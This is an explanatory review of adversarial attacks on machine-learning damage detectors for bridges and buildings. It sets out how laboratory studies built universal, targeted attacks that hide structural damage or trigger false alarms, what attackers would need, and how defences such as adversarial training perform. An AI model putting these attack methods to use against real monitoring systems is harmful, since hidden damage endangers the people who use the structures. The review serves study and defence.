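# Adversarial robustness of learned damage detectors in bridges and buildings, and what their assurance would require

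## How learned damage detectors work and how their input can mislead them

Structural health monitoring (SHM) is the repeated measurement of a structure in use to judge whether it is damaged. On bridges and buildings, it supplements inspectors, who visit at intervals and can examine only what they can reach. A typical system combines sensors that stay on the structure for months or years, equipment that stores and transmits their readings, and software that assesses the structure's condition from those readings. Engineers used to derive that software from a physical model of the structure. Since about 2000, they have increasingly used machine learning to fit it to data. A learned damage detector is a machine-learning model that takes sensor records or photographs as input and outputs a statement about damage, such as the label "healthy" or "damaged".

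Most learned damage detectors are still research prototypes. In *Roadmap*, a survey of artificial intelligence in structural health monitoring, Laflamme, Blasch and Ubertini (2026) find very few in use on real structures. Researchers have nevertheless begun to ask about a weakness known from image recognition, where a small, deliberate change to a picture can make a model give a wrong answer. How a bridge's damage detector could be misled in the same way depends on what data it receives and how it uses them to assign a label.

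### Why damage has to be inferred

Accelerometers measure acceleration and strain gauges measure stretching, but "Sensors cannot measure damage", as UC San Diego words one of the axioms that Worden, Farrar, Manson and Park set out for the field in 2007. A physical hypothesis connects the readings to damage, and *The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring* (Farrar, Dervilis and Worden, 2025) traces it back through the history of the subject. A structure's vibration depends on its mass, its stiffness and how it dissipates energy. Damage alters these properties, so a change in the vibration may reveal the damage. For example, a fatigue crack reduces stiffness locally, which lowers a natural frequency, and it also increases damping if its faces rub together.

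Damage can have very little effect on the frequencies at which a structure vibrates. In the simplest case, a mass m on a spring of stiffness k vibrates at the frequency f = (1/2π)√(k/m), so a 2% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by only about 1%. A crack in one girder may reduce the stiffness of the whole bridge by far less than 2%. According to Farrar and colleagues, the low natural frequencies usually don't change significantly until damage is severe enough to change the path of the load through the structure.

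Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss (2026) point out in *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring through Conditional Covariances* that harmless influences such as weather and use can shift the measurements about as much as severe damage does. Farrar and colleagues show that an undamaged bridge's first bending shape differed between 10:00 and 17:30 on the same day because the sun had warmed one side in the morning and the other in the afternoon. A detector therefore has to pick out a small change caused by damage amid a large harmless one. Records from a damaged structure can resemble records from a healthy one, so classification is hard even before anyone tampers with the data.

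### One record, from sensor to label

Engineers commonly divide monitoring into four steps. A laboratory record from a three-storey test frame at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States illustrates each step. Champneys, Green and colleagues (2021) trained a detector on records from this frame, as reported in *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack*.

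The first step, operational evaluation, is to decide what counts as damage and which conditions the system must tolerate. On the frame, "damage" means a bumper between the second and third storeys, which the structure strikes when the two floors move far enough relative to each other. A smaller gap simulates worse damage, and the gaps range from 0.20 mm down to 0.05 mm. An extra mass of 1.2 kg counts as harmless variation. An 87.5% cut in the stiffness of a column also counts as harmless because it represents environmental change, though an engineer might well call it damage on a real building. The frame has 17 states, nine labelled undamaged and eight damaged.

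A shaker drives the base with a random force while accelerometers record the motion of the storeys. Each test captures 25.6 seconds of vibration at 320 readings a second, which gives 8,192 readings per sensor. Champneys and colleagues split each recording in half to get more examples, for a total of 1,700.

The third step turns readings into damage-sensitive features, quantities that change when the structure is damaged. Champneys and colleagues used frequency response functions, curves that show how strongly the structure vibrates at each frequency for a given input. The curves peak at the structure's natural frequencies. On this frame, the harmless changes mostly move the peaks, while the bumper shows up more at the higher frequencies, so the curves help to tell the two apart. The researchers joined the curves end to end and rescaled them, reducing the record to 1,640 numbers.

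In the last step, a small neural network with 16 hidden units uses those numbers to assign one of the 17 labels. On 500 records not used in training, it chose the right label 98.6% of the time. Two of its errors were false alarms, in which it classified a healthy structure as damaged. It never missed damage by classifying a damaged structure as healthy. The remaining errors confused one degree of damage with another.

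Some detectors combine the third and fourth steps. Azimi, Dadras Eslamlou and Pekcan (2020) explain in *Data-Driven Structural Health Monitoring and Damage Detection through Deep Learning* that a deep learning network, which has many layers, learns its own features from the raw data during training. Engineers then don't have to design the features, but they also lose a stage at which they could plot a familiar curve and notice that it looks odd.

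### Vibration, guided waves and images

Most vibration monitoring relies on whatever already shakes the structure, because attaching a laboratory shaker to every bridge is impractical. A much-used example is KW51, a 115 m steel arch railway bridge near Leuven in Belgium, where trains, wind and vehicles passing underneath supply this ambient vibration. The data come from Maes and Lombaert, who describe the campaign in *Monitoring Railway Bridge KW51 Before, During, and After Retrofitting* (2021). The whole bridge has 12 accelerometers, 16 strain gauges and two displacement sensors, according to *Physics-informed Multiple-Input Operators for efficient dynamic response prediction of structures* (2025). An hourly analysis extracts 14 natural frequencies from the vibration (*Structural Health Monitoring with Functional Data*, 2024).

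Guided ultrasonic waves work on a much smaller scale. A transducer sends a high-frequency pulse into a plate or rail, whose shape guides the wave along it to a second transducer that records it. A crack in the path scatters or delays the wave. *Evaluation of the Transverse Crack Depth of Rail Bottoms* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used 350 kHz waves and a neural network to monitor cracks 3.3 mm deep in the foot of a rail. Damage of that size would hardly change the natural frequencies of a whole bridge. Laboratory tests of the method often simulate damage with a removable object. In the dataset behind *WaveGraphNet* (2026), the object is an aluminium disk stuck to a composite plate with tacky tape.

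Photographs are the third kind of data. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) uses 2,895 drone images of seven bridges, with 19,582 hand-outlined defects of eight types, including cracks, rust and spalling (concrete that has flaked away). The training and test images come from separate stretches of bridge, because having photographs of the same crack from neighbouring viewpoints in both sets would have made the test too easy. A person can check an image's label by looking at the image but can't check a vibration record's label that way, and this difference affects how an attack on a vibration record can be defined.

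### Learning from damage, or only from health

The Los Alamos network is a supervised classifier, so it needed labelled records of both the damaged and undamaged conditions. Records of damage hardly exist for real structures. Farrar and colleagues explain that designers of valuable structures leave wide safety margins, so damage within the design life is rare, and that when it does occur, the owner either retires the structure or repairs it, which changes its normal condition. Owners will not damage a bridge just to obtain training data. Engineers can simulate damage or borrow labelled records from a similar structure, but Farrar and colleagues warn that borrowing from one that is too different can make the results worse.

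Novelty detection avoids the problem by learning only how the healthy structure behaves and flagging departures from that, but its output is less informative. Under the 2007 axioms, a method without labelled damage can establish that damage exists and where, but generally not its type or severity. Farrar and colleagues were stricter in 2025, assigning damage location to supervised classifiers as well. Azimi and colleagues, however, describe a laboratory steel bridge with ten novelty detectors, one for each sensor, where the sensors with the highest novelty rates gave the approximate position of a loose bolt.

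Kamali, Ceravolo and Marzani (2026), in *Data-Informed Finite Element Modeling of Thermal Effects in Bridges*, applied a very small novelty detector to KW51, with just two features, the natural frequencies of the second and fourth modes of vibration. Write the pair as f, the average healthy pair as μ, and the table of their variances and covariance as Σ. The detector then computes

D(f) = √[(f − μ) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)ᵀ]

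and raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. This quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a record lies from the healthy average relative to the usual scatter, and it takes direction into account. Suppose that two frequencies normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both rise by one standard deviation, D is about 1.0. If one rises and the other falls by that same amount, D is about 4.5, because the healthy bridge almost never behaves that way.

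On KW51, the average distance was 0.9 for healthy test records and 10.7 after the bridge had changed. The detector flagged every record from the changed bridge and 1.88% of the healthy ones. With one record an hour, that is a false alarm about every two days if a single record can trigger an alarm. The change was a repair that strengthened the connections between the diagonals and the rest of the bridge. Kamali and colleagues attribute the repair to a construction error, while Maes and Lombaert attribute it to observed damage. The test therefore showed that the detector could detect a repair. A novelty detector cannot tell a repair from a crack, or either of them from a faulty sensor.

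Temperature is the usual cause of unwanted novelty. The standard remedy, data normalization, predicts each feature's average from the weather and subtracts it. Neumann and colleagues show that this can fall short because temperature may also change how much the features scatter and how strongly they correlate, and subtracting an average doesn't remove those effects.

### Adversarial examples in a detector with two features

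An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gives a wrong answer. In symbols, let M be the model, x a record that M labels correctly, and ε (epsilon) the largest change allowed. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

M(x′) ≠ M(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

while the true condition of the structure stays the same. The bars stand for a measure of distance, and ε is the perturbation budget.

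For example, a hypothetical detector could use the drops in two of a bridge's natural frequencies since it was sound, x₁ and x₂, each in units of its ordinary scatter. It labels the bridge "damaged" if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 4. A damaged bridge produces the record (2.5, 2.1), which sums to 4.6, so the detector labels it correctly. Lowering both numbers by 0.35 changes the record to (2.15, 1.75), which sums to 3.9, so the detector outputs "healthy" although the bridge is still damaged.

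Three common measures give different sizes for this change. The largest change to any single number (the L∞ distance) is 0.35, the straight-line distance (L2) is 0.49, and the sum of all the changes (L1) is 0.70. Someone able to alter only the first feature would have to lower it by 0.70 to reach the same sum of 3.9. This second attack is the same size as the first by L1 but twice as large by L∞, so a test with an L∞ budget of 0.5 would include only the first. A claim that a detector withstands changes "up to ε" therefore means little without the measure and the units. The right measure depends on whether an attacker could change every sensor's readings a little or one sensor's readings a lot.

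The budget also needs a sensible upper limit. An attacker who can change the record without restriction can replace it with a genuine one from when the structure was undamaged, and no detector that works from that record alone could detect the substitution. Preventing such substitutions requires securing the sensors and the data link.

With photographs, researchers justify a small limit on how much an attack may change the image by the fact that a person still sees the same object. Champneys and colleagues concede that vibration data has no obvious equivalent, since a person is unlikely to recognise damage in a raw signal. They instead compared frequency response curves, from which a trained engineer can read natural frequencies and damping, and judged by eye whether an altered curve still resembled its true class more than the false one. That is reasonable for a first demonstration, but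 two engineers might judge the same curve differently.

What an attacker knows matters as much as what they may change. In a white-box attack, they have full knowledge of the model. If they know the rule is x₁ + x₂ > 4, they can work out that lowering both features equally gets below the threshold with the least change to either. For a neural network, they can use the gradient, which gives the effect on the output of a small change in each input number. Champneys and colleagues associate this level of access mainly with insiders, and with models whose details are public. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit records and observe the answers, so they have to find the boundary by trial and error. Champneys and colleagues cite an argument that a cap on queries defeats any attack that needs many thousands of them. A detector that labels a bridge's condition once an hour limits the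 attacker to 8,760 queries a year, unless they obtain a copy of the software and can run it at will.

In the KW51 detector, healthy records had an average distance of 0.9 and records from the strengthened bridge 10.7, with the threshold somewhere in between. The low healthy average suggests that the threshold is much nearer the healthy end. If so, a modest change to the input could cause a false alarm, while hiding the strengthening would take a large change. Early damage would be easier to hide than the strengthening because its signal is fainter.

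### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Accuracy is the share of correct labels on records that resemble the training data. It can make a detector look much better than it is when damage is rare. If one record in a thousand comes from a damaged structure, a program that always outputs "healthy" is 99.9% accurate but misses every case of damage, so the rates of false alarms and missed damage have to be reported separately. Robustness figures are also meaningful only alongside these error rates, because the same program is perfectly robust to attack, since no change to its input alters its output.

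Tolerating random noise, such as electrical interference in a cable, is different from resisting an attacker, because random changes mostly cancel out. In the two-feature example, suppose each number goes up or down by 0.35 at random. The four equally likely sums are 5.3, 4.6, 4.6 and 3.9, so noise produces the wrong label one time in four, whereas an attacker who can change each number by the same amount succeeds every time. The gap widens with the number of features. If d features count equally, an attacker who shifts each by ε moves the sum by dε, while random shifts of that size typically move it by about √d × ε. For the 1,640 features in the Los Alamos records, that is 1,640ε against roughly 40ε. A neural network is not a simple sum, but it behaves approximately like one for small changes to any one record. A detector can therefore pass a demanding noise test and still fail under a deliberate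 change far smaller than the noise.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and it can occur without anyone intending it. The healthy baseline for KW51 runs from October 2018 to mid-May 2019, so it contains no high summer. The detector's false alarm rate of 1.88% was measured on records from the same months and therefore does not measure how it would label a healthy bridge in a July heatwave. Frost raises a similar problem. Near 0 °C, the ballast under the track freezes and stiffens, and some of the bridge's frequencies begin to vary differently with temperature. A detector with no frost in its training data could classify the first cold night as a structural change.

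Adversarial robustness is a detector's ability to keep the correct label under the worst input change within a stated limit. Noise and shift tests sample conditions that arise by chance or with the seasons, while a robustness test must search for the most harmful change. High accuracy on unseen records does not show that a detector is robust. The Los Alamos network labelled 98.6% of unseen records correctly, but mislabelled nearly all of them when Champneys and colleagues attacked it.

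### Assurance and certification

Owners who want to rely on a detector need reasons to trust it. The terms for this, assurance and certification, are often confused. Assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It may produce an assurance case, a structured argument that sets out the owner's claims about the detector and the evidence for each. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body, which checks a product, person or organisation against published requirements and issues a certificate if the requirements are met.

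A certificate shows only that a detector meets the scheme's requirements. If those cover accuracy on unseen records but not deliberate changes to the data, a detector could be certified without an adversarial test. An owner can also build a sound assurance case where no certification scheme exists. Laflamme and colleagues list certification for safety-critical uses and a lack of data to support the methods' capabilities among the possible reasons why so few AI methods have reached real structures.

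## Attacks computed on laboratory vibration records

Champneys and colleagues attacked the Los Alamos detector in a paper published online in 2020 and in print in 2021. They knew of no earlier work on adversarial examples in structural health monitoring. The closest precedent they cite is from 2018, when Specht and colleagues fooled a neural network trained to detect failures in a production system. Most other research had dealt with images. Before describing their experiment, Champneys and colleagues worked out how someone might gain access to a damage detector.

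### Where an attacker could interfere

The analysis covers the sensors, the stored data and the model. An attacker could install a fake sensor, feed a false signal to a real one, or eavesdrop. They could also copy training records and model files from the data store and prepare an attack elsewhere. The main worry at the model is an insider, although an outsider might obtain the same knowledge by spying or by deceiving staff.

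An attacker often needs more than one kind of access. Stolen training records help in designing an altered record, but the attacker still needs a way to get it into the system, such as a tampered sensor. An attacker who can tamper with a sensor but knows nothing about the model has little idea what data to feed it.

Attacks also differ in how long they last. In an "example search", the attacker computes a change for one particular record. In a "universal example search", they look for a single rule that turns every record into an adversarial example. Such a rule is harder to find because it has to work on all the records, but the attacker can then apply it continuously. One altered record may be enough to cause a false alarm on a bridge, but an attacker hiding damage has to succeed on every new record because the damage is still there.

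A targeted attack aims for a wrong label chosen in advance, such as "healthy" for a damaged structure, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. On the Los Alamos frame, an untargeted attack could succeed by getting a 0.10 mm bumper gap labelled as 0.13 mm, an error that would matter little to an owner. Attackers can also corrupt the training data before the detector goes into use. CEA-List's *When cyberattacks cross the physical divide* (2026) describes one such case, in which a physical signal triggers a planted backdoor.

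### The white-box attack on the three-storey frame

Champneys and colleagues chose an attack that was both universal and targeted, which is a demanding combination. The detector they attacked had labelled 98.6% of the 500 test records correctly and missed no damage. To select it, they had tried networks with 1 to 100 hidden nodes and kept the simplest of those with the best validation accuracy.

Champneys and colleagues used a second neural network to try to make this detector label every undamaged record as the worst damage state, the 0.05 mm gap, and every damaged record as the normal condition. The attacking network takes in the 1,640 numbers that describe a record, passes them through 200 hidden units and outputs 1,640 altered numbers, which go to the detector. It has about 25 times as many adjustable weights as the detector.

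They trained it in two phases. In the "listening" phase, it learned to reproduce records unchanged, which required no contact with the detector. In the "learning" phase, they connected it to the detector and adjusted the attacking network's weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

J = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ + (λ/NL) Σᵢ Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ)²

Here N is the number of records, L = 1,640 is the number of values in each, and pᵢ is the probability that the detector assigns to the attacker's chosen label for record i. The original and altered values are xᵢₖ and x′ᵢₖ. The first term falls as the detector becomes more confident in the wrong label. The second term grows as the altered record moves away from the original, and λ sets its weight. Because this was a white-box attack, the researchers could compute the gradient of J through the detector to find which changes to the records would reduce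 J most.

The researchers set λ to 1 to weight the two terms equally, but this still permits large changes to the record. If the detector gives the chosen label a probability of 1%, the first term is about 4.6, and raising the probability to 99% cuts it to 0.01. Because the features had been rescaled to a variance of 1, moving every number in the record by two standard deviations adds only 4 to the loss. An attack that needed a change that large would therefore still lower the total.

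The loss also contains no perturbation budget, which would set a limit ε on the size of any change. It only penalizes larger changes more heavily. Champneys and colleagues don't report the size of the changes their network made, so their result can't be restated as a failure at a particular ε. They also don't compare these changes with random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect came from choosing the changes deliberately.

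On unseen records, the attack made the detector label 99.58% of the damaged records as undamaged and 100% of the undamaged records as damaged. Only one of the roughly 240 damaged records was still labelled as damaged. At that rate, a damaged bridge that produced one record an hour would still trigger a correct alarm about every ten days. But the novelty detector on the KW51 railway bridge had a false alarm rate that would produce one about every two days, so an engineer could easily dismiss the correct alarm as false.

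Champneys and colleagues found the altered healthy records almost indistinguishable from the originals. The altered damaged records kept their general shape, but their variance looked different, possibly because the bumper makes the curves rougher at high frequencies and the attack has to disguise this. Some of the difference could also come from the attacking network, since passing 1,640 numbers through 200 units tends to lose fine detail.

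The researchers also plotted the records along the two directions in which the dataset varies most. The attack moved the records only a short way on this plot, which they took as a sign that most of the records' structure had survived. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the plot would hardly show a change made up of many small shifts in other directions, which is the kind of change one would expect from an adversarial attack on 1,640 numbers.

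### Why the black-box attack produced the wrong kind of record

An attacker who cannot see inside the detector cannot compute its gradient, and a blind search over the 1,640 numbers in a record would take far too long. Champneys and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then rebuilds it, to describe a record with only ten numbers. The detector labelled the rebuilt records much as it had labelled the originals, so the ten numbers kept the information about damage.

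The attack then multiplied those ten numbers by a matrix and added a constant to each result, which left 110 values to choose. An evolutionary algorithm tried many sets of values, kept the ones with the lowest loss and combined them into new candidates.

The attack again caused false alarms and missed damage in almost every case, but the altered records now looked more like the attacker's target class than their original class. A damaged record labelled "healthy", for example, resembled a healthy one. Champneys and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's decoder turned small changes in the ten numbers into large changes in the curve. A simpler explanation is that ten numbers can describe only the main ways in which genuine records differ, so changing them mostly turns one plausible record into another. Such an attack comes close to replacing the record with a genuine healthy one, and with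 λ at 1 the loss barely penalised this.

The researchers then tried a variant that altered one record at a time, with a larger λ. They show a hidden-damage example made with λ = 80 and a false alarm made with λ = 40. At λ = 80, the same gain in the first term would offset the penalty for an average change of only about a quarter of a standard deviation. These curves showed no significant change in natural frequency or damping, and the researchers thought the curves might fool a person. But the variant changed both the scope of the attack and the penalty, so the results don't show which change explains the difference from the earlier attack.

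Champneys and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the most threatening examples from a large group, and they fairly point out that an attacker could do the same. But they don't report what share of attempts produced a usable record, which an owner would want to know.

The number of queries is a bigger problem. The evolutionary search used 100 candidate transformations over 100 iterations, and the researchers ran it ten times. Each of these roughly 100,000 trials needed at least one answer from the detector, which would take more than 11 years at one answer an hour. The search also used the detector's probabilities, not just its labels, and the attacker had a set of labelled training records. The experiment therefore represents an attacker who has the owner's data and can run a copy of the software at will, but can't look inside it. This could be someone at a contractor, but not an ordinary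 outsider.

### Bearings and traffic

In *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with no inside access to the detector, although their data come from rotating machinery rather than structures. They call white-box attacks unrealistic because industrial fault detectors usually run on protected private servers. Champneys and colleagues had considered white-box attacks more realistic for structural health monitoring, chiefly because of insiders.

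Lee and colleagues used a transfer attack, which needs no queries to the target. The attacker trains a separate model, computes adversarial examples against it, and relies on those examples also fooling the target. They used vibration records from two sets of bearing tests, each with a normal state and three kinds of fault. Each record had 2,048 readings, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and the perturbation budget was 0.1. They don't name the distance measure. If the budget applies to each reading, as is usual for the attacks they build on, a reading could change by up to 5% of the record's full range.

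Ordinary attacks alter the waveform until the attacker's own model makes a mistake. Lee and colleagues added a second aim, which concerns the spectrum, the strength of the vibration at each frequency. They first averaged the spectra of all records in each state. Then, for a record with spectrum F, they made this quantity as large as possible:

T = max(‖F − φ_true‖² − ‖F − φ_other‖² + ξ, 0)

Here φ_true is the average spectrum for the bearing's real state, φ_other is the average for a different state, and ξ is a fixed margin. T grows as the record's spectrum moves away from φ_true and towards φ_other. The attack targets the spectrum because it depends on the bearing and not on any one model, so changing it should be more likely to fool a model the attacker has never seen.

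They tested six network designs, using each in turn as the attacker's model against the other five, and reported F1 scores, where 1 means no errors. In targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen state, the average score over all 30 pairs fell to about 0.78 on the first dataset and 0.57 on the second. Under projected gradient descent, a standard attack from image recognition that changes only the waveform, the averages were about 0.90 and 0.74. Taking frequency into account made the attack more effective, but most of the targeted networks still classified a good share of the records correctly.

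Results varied widely around the averages. One design built to cope with noise scored about 0.98 on the first dataset whichever model the attacker used, but only 0.69 to 0.81 on the second. An owner could not have relied on the first result when choosing a detector for the second set of machines. Similarity between the attacker's model and the model under attack also mattered. When the attack aimed at arbitrary wrong labels on the second dataset, the standard method computed on one recurrent network reduced a closely related network's score to 0, while the frequency method left it at 0.34.

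A transfer attack would probably be harder against a damage detector for a bridge than against one for bearings. Bearings are mass-produced, and anyone can download records of faulty ones. A bridge is close to unique, so a model trained on another bridge might be a poor substitute for the model under attack. An outsider would probably first need data from the bridge itself, which makes theft from the data store more serious than it might seem.

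*Human threats in AI-driven asset management systems* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a case study from Aalto University in Finland on deep-learning detectors that use bridge vibrations from traffic events. It describes disturbances that make healthy signals appear damaged or damaged signals appear healthy, and presents methods of attack and defence. Its stated goal is to draw public attention to the weakness.

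On the Los Alamos frame, a shaker applied the same kind of random force in every test, and the researchers recorded it. On a bridge, the force comes from vehicles of different weights and speeds, and the monitoring system usually does not measure it. Healthy records therefore differ a lot from one another, and an engineer has no fixed pattern to compare with a suspicious record.

In 2026, Smarsly's *Digital Immune Systems for Civil Infrastructure* treated altered sensor data as a recognised threat to monitoring models. That view still rests on few experiments, and the ones with detailed numbers were done on a laboratory frame and on bearings.

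### What counts as an unnoticeable change

Champneys and colleagues considered an altered curve convincing if it still looked more like its true class than the false one. The white-box attacks produced curves that met this standard, but the universal black-box attacks did not. They concluded that the universal black-box curves would have little chance of fooling a human observer.

That conclusion seems doubtful when the aim is to hide damage. An engineer who doesn't know that a bridge is damaged might review a record that the detector has labelled "healthy". If the curve still looks like that of a damaged bridge, the engineer may notice that it disagrees with the label, but a curve that looks like that of a healthy bridge gives no reason to object. The records that failed the test could therefore deceive this engineer better than the ones that passed. To catch them, the engineer would need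 something to compare them with, such as last week's record or readings from a sensor that the attacker couldn't reach.

The attack by Lee and colleagues fits this second idea of deception because it gives a faulty bearing's record features of a normal one. In their example, the altered waveform looks the same as the original, but the spectrum is stronger near 4.2 kHz and 8.4 kHz, where a normal bearing vibrates strongly. They call such records indistinguishable in both waveform and spectrum. That claim holds only for an engineer who doesn't have the original spectrum, because comparing the two would show the difference.

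*Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (Coda, Clymer and colleagues, 2022) takes a different approach, adding a signal made up mainly of frequencies that the data already contain. An engineer looking for an unfamiliar frequency would be unlikely to find one. The same signal works regardless of when it starts, so the attacker doesn't have to compute anything for each record.

Noise probably makes this easier for the attacker, because an engineer who expects background noise in every record is less likely to question a little more of it. Showing that a change is smaller than the ordinary scatter between healthy records would not prove it undetectable, because two frequencies can each stay within their usual range and still form a combination that the Mahalanobis distance would flag.

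It would be better to define an unnoticeable change by the check it has to pass, because a change might escape someone looking at the waveform and still fail a statistical comparison with last month's records. Champneys and colleagues judged similarity by eye, and Lee and colleagues also relied on plots. Neither group reports testing the altered records with a statistical check that an automated system could run every hour.

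The curves can also be checked against physics, because a natural frequency belongs to the whole structure. Its peak should appear at about the same frequency in every storey's curve, except where a storey hardly moves in that mode. The loss that Champneys and colleagues used has no term for this, so their network could lower the loss with a set of curves that no real frame would produce.

Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, computed attacks that obey physical constraints. In their scenario, a neural network classifies a wave source from the signal that reaches a detector. The attacker controls only the waves that an interfering device emits, and the equations for wave propagation determine what arrives. Bassett and colleagues still found signals that caused wrong classifications with almost imperceptible changes to the received spectrogram.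 Physical limits alone therefore don't rule out such attacks, at least in computed examples. It is an open question whether this is also true of a structure with many sensors, because one disturbance would have to produce the right change at all of them at once.

### How far the results apply to real structures

The bumper that simulated damage on the Los Alamos frame caused impacts like those of a loose, rattling joint or a crack that opens and closes, which produce a strong signal at high frequencies. A gradual loss of stiffness from corrosion would look more like this dataset's cuts in column stiffness, which the detector had learned to disregard as harmless. Early damage on a real structure also usually produces a fainter signal than the bumper did, so it should be easier to hide. The experiment may therefore understate the danger, but it does not show by how much.

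The frame was tested 50 times in each state, and Champneys and colleagues cut each test into two consecutive records of 12.8 seconds, so the records are not all independent. If the researchers picked the 500 test records at random, about 70% of them would have had their other half among the records used for training and validation. They don't say whether they kept the halves together. If they didn't, the detector's reported accuracy of 98.6% could be too high. The attack's success rate on "unseen" records could be too high as well, because a rule that works on one half of a test will tend to work on the other. The finding that the detector can be fooled would still stand, but the claim that a single rule fools it on data the attacker has never seen would be weaker.

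The attack's greatest limitation is probably that it changes computed features, not sensor signals. The attacking network needs all 1,640 numbers before it can work out the change, and those numbers exist only after the vibration has ended and the software has turned the readings into curves. The attacker must therefore intervene between the feature extraction and the classifier. An attacker at the sensors would have to find signals for the base and all three storeys that the software would turn into the same altered curves. A fixed added signal, like the one Coda and colleagues designed, avoids the wait but still has to reach the sensors.

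An attacker who is already inside the software could change the output from "damaged" to "healthy" without using an adversarial example, and Champneys and colleagues concede that someone with total access could easily bypass the safeguards. The advantage of an adversarial example for such an attacker is that the stored record matches the false label. If an investigator later runs that record through an untouched copy of the detector, the result will again be "healthy". An owner who archives the raw sensor signals somewhere else and recomputes the features from them could expose the change. The white-box attack also requires knowledge of the model, which is one reason for the dispute over whether suppliers should have to disclose their designs.

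Champneys and colleagues attacked only one small supervised classifier. However, they cite Papernot and colleagues, who found the same weakness in support vector machines and decision trees, and Gilmer and colleagues, who showed that adversarial examples exist for any model in a simplified geometric case with many dimensions. Other classifiers that use whole response curves are therefore probably vulnerable too. This argument is much weaker for a novelty detector with two features, like the one on KW51. To hide a change from that detector, an attacker would have to bring the two natural frequencies back close to their healthy values, and an engineer could check those two numbers against an independent measurement.

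## Defences tested in the laboratory and what they guarantee

Champneys and colleagues attacked an undefended detector, without setting a perturbation budget or comparing their attack with random noise. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models*, set a budget, made the comparison with random noise, and then tested five defences on two structures. Much of what is known about defending structural damage detectors comes from this one paper.

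### A cracked model bridge and the Los Alamos frame

The first structure is a 1:20 model of a real three-span bridge. Its damage is more realistic than the bumper on the Los Alamos frame, because a concentrated load cracked the model. The detector has to tell four states apart: no damage, one crack, two cracks and two larger cracks. To imitate traffic, the researchers towed a 0.3 kg car across the deck in 15 seconds. Twelve accelerometers under the beam recorded vertical motion and six on its side recorded horizontal motion, all at 8,192 readings a second.

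A deep network labels very short records cut from these recordings, each with 20 readings per sensor, or 2.4 milliseconds of vibration. The paper gives the size of a record as 320 values, which would fit 16 sensors, but 20 readings from 18 sensors make 360. The calculations below use 320, and using 360 would change them by only about 6%. A record this short contains less than one cycle of any vibration below about 410 Hz, so the network can hardly be measuring natural frequencies. It probably relies on how the readings compare across the sensors.

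The second structure is the Los Alamos frame, with the same 1,640-number response curves as before and a small network of 17 hidden units.

The networks labelled 99.51% of the bridge records and 99.60% of the frame records correctly. Both figures cover the whole dataset, including the 70% of records used to train the networks. If the bridge records don't overlap, one crossing yields about 6,100 of them, and all 270,000 could come from about 44 crossings, so accuracy on a new crossing might well be lower. Comparisons between the models are still useful because they were all evaluated in the same way.

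Both detectors would have passed a test that used only random noise. Noise of size 0.003 reduced the bridge network's accuracy to 94.03%. An attack of the same size reduced it to 26.75%, using the basic iterative method, which repeatedly shifts every reading a little in the direction that increases the network's error. The frame's network was 98.94% accurate under noise of size 0.1 but only 6.53% accurate under an attack of that size. When the noise was ten times as large, the frame's network was still 84.76% accurate.

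### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to make its average loss L on labelled records as small as possible. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst version of each record that an attacker could produce within the budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a record, y its true label and δ the attacker's change. This is a minimax problem, in which the maximum represents an attacker looking for the most harmful change and the minimum represents an engineer choosing weights that limit the harm.

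In practice, training alternates between attack and repair:

1. Take a small batch of labelled records.
2. Attack the current network by moving each record in small steps, x ← Π[x + α sign(∇ₓL)]. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to move each reading, α is the step size, and Π pulls back any reading that has gone beyond the budget.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered records, keeping their true labels.
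4. Repeat with a new batch, computing the attack afresh because the network has changed.

This version of adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack. For the bridge model, Yang and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.0003 each. They also tried fast adversarial training, which needs less computation because it takes one large step from a random starting point.

The hypothetical two-feature detector shows why such training can reduce accuracy on unaltered records. Its threshold was a sum of 4, and the attack lowered a damaged record's sum from 4.6 to 3.9. Training would therefore lower the threshold to just under 3.9. A healthy record with a sum of 3.95, which the old threshold classified correctly, would then cause a false alarm even without an attack.

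If the engineer could find the maximum loss an attack within the budget could cause on each record, and make that loss small, no such attack would succeed on those records. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and tested how close gradient steps come to the true maximum. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using gradients would not do much better, but conceded that isolated, more harmful changes could exist.

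Silva and Najafirad (2020) explain in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* that the attack used in training gives only a lower bound on the worst loss. A guarantee needs an upper bound, because an adversarially trained network may resist every attack tried on it and still fail against a more effective one.

### Circle loss

Yang and colleagues changed adversarial training by training on a mixture of three attacks and adding a term called circle loss, which came from 2020 research on teaching networks to judge similarity.

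Before a network chooses a label, it turns the record into an internal list of numbers. Circle loss compares these lists for pairs of records. Let sₚ be a record's similarity to another record of the same state, and sₙ its similarity to a record of a different state. Then

L_circle = log[ 1 + Σ exp(αₙsₙ − αₚsₚ) ]

where the sum runs over all such pairings. The loss falls as records of the same state become more alike and records of different states less alike. The weights αₙ and αₚ grow when a similarity is far from its target, so training works hardest on the worst pairs. The full training loss is the ordinary classification loss on the attacked records plus β times the circle loss, with β set to 0.01 for the bridge and 0.1 for the frame.

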